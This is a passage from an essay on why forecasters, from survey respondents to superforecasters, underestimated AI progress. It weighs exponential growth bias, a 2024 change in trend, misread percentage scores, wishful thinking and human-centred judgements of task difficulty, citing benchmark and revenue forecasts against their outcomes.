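| Judging AI by what people find hard | tasks that are hard for people | tasks that are easy for people |

The revenue forecasts are the best test of exponential growth bias, because revenue compounds and isn't capped at 100%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey mostly knew how to compound but underestimated the growth rate. The survey gave them a starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars. If revenue had tripled to reach that figure in the previous year, adding the same dollar increase again would have given less than 8 billion. The median forecast was 16 billion, so the typical respondent expected a great deal of compounding. Epoch AI found that many of those who explained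 their answers had multiplied revenue by two or three. The starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, 6.4 billion, would still have given only 19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The bias also does not explain well why some groups underestimated AI progress more than others. Superforecasters are used to working with numbers, so they should be less prone to the bias than other people, but Todd places them with the public as the groups that underestimated progress most. The bias may still explain some of the public's errors.

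Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow mainly because progress sped up in 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the slower and faster trends. METR later estimated that time horizons doubled every 196.5 days on the slower trend and every 88.6 days on the faster one. At those rates, a time horizon grows about sevenfold or 73-fold over 18 months. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 22-fold, which is less than a third of the growth if the fast trend continues. A forecaster can therefore be far off without making an arithmetic error. But a change in 2024 cannot explain why Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong in 2022.

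Choosing a figure between two trends is also a form of deliberate caution, and it may have been sensible, because even that figure would have been too high if the fast trend had ended. Such caution looks wise if growth stops and biased if it continues, as it did for AI and solar power. Growth mostly continued over the past two years, so that period can't show whether forecasters were too cautious in general.

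Todd also admits to misreading percentage scores, in which a small rise from a low level can represent a lot of progress. Steinhardt's contest fits this explanation, because the MATH score started low and rose much faster than expected. So do some of the forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey, whose respondents guessed too low on two tests that started at 35% or less and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72%.

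| Test | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

FrontierMath is an exception, because scores on it also started low but the forecast was right. Using a better unit would not have corrected Todd's own forecast for that test, either. His figures of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply that log-odds would rise by about 1 a year, but they rose by about 3 in the first nine months of 2026. Misread percentages also can't explain errors about revenue or time horizons, which are not percentages.

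Wishful thinking could explain why company leaders, who gain from high expectations, were too optimistic. It explains the AI Digest survey less well. Three quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so they presumably did not want AI's dangers to grow quickly. Consistent with wishful thinking, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk in 2025, which it did. But they gave chances of 60% and 65% that it would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act on their own, and it raised those too. This explanation is hard to test because nobody measured what the respondents hoped for.

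The last explanation is the main hypothesis of *Human Learning about AI* (2024), that people judge how hard a task is for AI by features that matter for humans. They would expect open problems in mathematics to be hard for AI because few people can solve them, and driving to be easy because almost any adult can learn it. This would explain why forecasts predicted progress too late in mathematics and too early in driverless cars, a combination that exponential growth bias cannot produce. It is less clear that AI researchers make this mistake, since they know that different tasks are hard for machines and for people.

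No single explanation covers all the errors. The change in trend and forecasters' caution about it probably explain much of the underestimation since 2024, and misread percentages probably explain part of the error on tests. Exponential growth bias explains little of the error among forecasters who wrote down a growth rate.

### How much forecasters relied on intuition

The experiments on exponential growth bias mostly prevented people from calculating. The forecasters could calculate, but not all of them did. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning work, although information in the survey implied that 1.82 was the maximum. Others described their answers as naive guesses. For Cybench, several ignored the past scores and argued that the test was hard, or that companies would not want to publish high scores. Todd calls his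 own panel forecasts rushed.

Surveys of AI researchers rely on intuition even more. Respondents have no past data to extrapolate when they estimate when machines will do every task better than people, so they have to guess. Exponential growth bias might influence their guesses, but the answers don't show whether it did, because respondents never state a growth rate.

Even careful forecasters use judgement at some point. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. A spreadsheet can do the compounding correctly, but AI forecasters still need judgement, mostly to decide which past period to extend, whether growth will slow, and whether a test measures what matters.

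A forecasting panel could find the source of its errors by asking each forecaster for a growth rate as well as a final figure. Schonger and Sele did something similar when they compared people's estimates of avoided infections with their other two answers. If a forecaster's final figure is lower than her growth rate implies, she has misjudged the compounding. If the two agree but the outcome is higher, her growth rate was too low, and lessons about exponential growth would not improve her next forecast.
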